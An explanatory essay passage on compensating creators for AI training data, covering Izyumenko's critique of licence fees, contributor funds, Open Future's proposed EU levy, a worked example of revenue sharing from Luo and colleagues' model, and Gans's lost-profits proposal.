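Elena Izyumenko, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, argued in an October 2026 paper that licence fees often go to publishers, record labels and film studios, which have usually acquired creators' economic rights (summarised in Rijo 2026, *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*). Stronger copyright may therefore enrich these companies without improving creators' pay. Izyumenko was replying to European politicians who have defended payment for AI training as a matter of creators' fundamental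 rights.

Izyumenko distinguishes copyright from the human right of authors. An international covenant in force since 1976 protects people's moral and material interests in works they created. A company that bought the copyright did not create the work, so paying the company does not automatically satisfy the author's right. According to Rijo, Izyumenko also examines a general AI levy for culture and a legal right to a small payment for each creator, and finds a weakness in both.

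Payment by influence would have the same problem, since the publisher could receive the extra money from a novel's high score. The author would benefit only if a contract or law guaranteed them a share.

### Funds and levies

A platform that holds its contributors' work can pay them from a fund. The stock-photo company Shutterstock does this through its Contributor Fund, which inspired the revenue-sharing rule that Luo and colleagues study. Under that rule, the platform divides a fixed fraction of its AI revenue equally among the creators who supply training data. The platform already knows whom to pay, but it also controls the terms. Such a fund pays nothing to a photographer whose pictures a developer scraped from a personal website.

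A levy could reach more contributors, because it applies to developers whether or not they have a relationship with them. The European policy organisation Open Future proposed one on 10 November 2026. Its *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) argues that individual licences can't cover most of the content that models learn from. The largest developers make deals with the largest copyright owners, which leaves out individual creators and smaller AI companies.

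Under the proposal, any company that sells access to a model trained on publicly available content would pay a percentage of the revenue from its EU customers into a single fund. At an illustrative rate of 2 percent, a company with €500 million of such revenue would pay €10 million, even if it trained the model outside Europe. Research and the release of open-source models would be exempt, but a company that sold access to an open-source model would still pay.

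In return, copyright owners would lose the right to opt their publicly available content out of training. Anyone who wanted to refuse or to negotiate a separate price would have to put the content behind a paywall or another access control. This would be a loss for a poet who wants people to read her work freely but doesn't want AI companies to train on it. The scheme would not cover payments for retrieval.

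Most of the fund would go to creators and copyright owners through collecting societies, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. Nobody could sign away the claim to payment. These rules address Izyumenko's concern, but their effect would depend on the size of the guaranteed share, which Open Future does not specify.

A fixed part of the money would go to libraries, archives, museums, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters. This could support organizations that keep text freely available, without anyone having to trace individual authors. But people who write blog posts or answer questions in forums seldom belong to a collecting society, so many of them would probably receive no money themselves.

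Like a fixed authors' share, a levy removes the developer's incentive to manipulate influence scores, but it gives the developer an incentive to make its revenue from models look small. For example, a company that built a model into its office software might argue that customers were paying for the software.

Open Future's proposal is a discussion paper for a European Commission consultation and contains no draft law. The AI company Mistral had called for a European levy earlier in 2026. Open Future consulted Mistral and another developer, Black Forest Labs, but takes sole responsibility for it.

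### When payment displaces a creator's own sales

Sharing AI revenue with creators can also change what a platform sells, as in the model by Luo and colleagues introduced earlier. The following example uses their illustrative parameters, scaled to 1,000 buyers and prices in dollars, for a platform with a better and a weaker creator.

The better creator's pictures are worth up to $70 to a buyer and the weaker creator's up to $40. Each creator's pictures are worth less to buyers whose taste differs from that creator's style. The AI system can match any taste, so its pictures are worth $55 to everyone. Creators receive 30 percent of the revenue from their own sales, and the weaker creator needs $516 to cover her costs.

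The platform can keep all the AI revenue or give the creators 30 percent of that too. It can divide the creators' share equally or by how much each creator's data improves the quality of the AI pictures.

| | No payment for data | Equal shares | Shares by contribution to quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of creators' pictures | $35.10 | $62.50 | $62.50 |
| Price of AI pictures | $55 | $55 | $55 |
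| Weaker creator's sales | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| Better creator's sales | 349 | 75 | 75 |
| AI sales | 602 | 925 | 925 |
| Weaker creator's income before costs | $516 | $7,631 | $5,550 |
| Better creator's income before costs | $3,675 | $9,038 | $11,119 |
| Platform's profit | $42,892 | $38,894 | $38,894 |
| Buyers' total gain | $6,209 | $281 | $281 |

Without payment for data, the platform keeps the full $55 from an AI picture but only about $25 from a creator's picture, so it would like to raise the price of creators' pictures to move more buyers to AI. But if that price rose above $35.10, the weaker creator would no longer cover her costs and would leave, taking her data with her.

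A share of the AI revenue covers the creator's costs even if she sells nothing, so the platform raises the price of her pictures to $62.50, more than they are worth to any buyer. Buyers lose because they can no longer get a creator's picture for $35.10, and the AI pictures are no better or cheaper than before.

Both creators are better off, and together they gain more than buyers and the platform lose. But the platform earns about $4,000 less in this example, so it would share the revenue only if a law required it. If the creators had higher costs, sharing could become more profitable for the platform, because it would otherwise have to keep its prices lower to retain them.

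Once AI improves enough that its pictures are worth $70 to every buyer, it displaces the better creator too. Both creators then sell nothing and earn money only from payments for their data.

Weighting the shares by contribution changes how much each creator receives but not what people buy. The better creator's data accounts for $35 of the AI picture's $55 value and the weaker creator's for $20, so they receive 64 and 36 percent of the creators' AI revenue. The platform still gives up 30 percent in total, so it has no reason to change its prices.

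In this example, the weaker creator may leave if her data adds less than about $2 to the value of an AI picture, because her weighted share no longer covers her costs at the prices the platform would choose. Her departure could still hurt the platform, since in the model her pictures also help buyers get what they want from the AI system. Luo and colleagues don't work out how the platform would respond.

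The result depends on creators being able to withdraw their data. If the platform had permanent rights to the pictures, losing a creator would do less damage to the AI system, and the platform would have less reason to protect her sales even without revenue sharing. Writers whose web text was scraped are in a similar position, because they can't threaten to take it back. Creators also keep more of their sales if buyers must work hard to get a good picture from the AI system.

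In October 2026, the economist Joshua Gans proposed compensating creators for lost profits. The total payment would then depend on the harm to creators instead of on AI revenue.

In the example, the weaker creator earned $1,031 from sales before the platform introduced AI, and the better creator earned $3,506. If AI reduced the weaker creator's sales income to zero and the better creator's to $1,406, as it does under revenue sharing, they would lose $1,031 and $2,100. Both losses are far below the $7,631 of AI revenue that each creator receives under equal shares.

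To compensate creators for lost profits, someone would have to estimate what each would have earned otherwise. The estimate depends on whether the comparison is with a world without the model or with a model trained without that creator's work. A blogger who gives her writing away has no profits to lose under either comparison.
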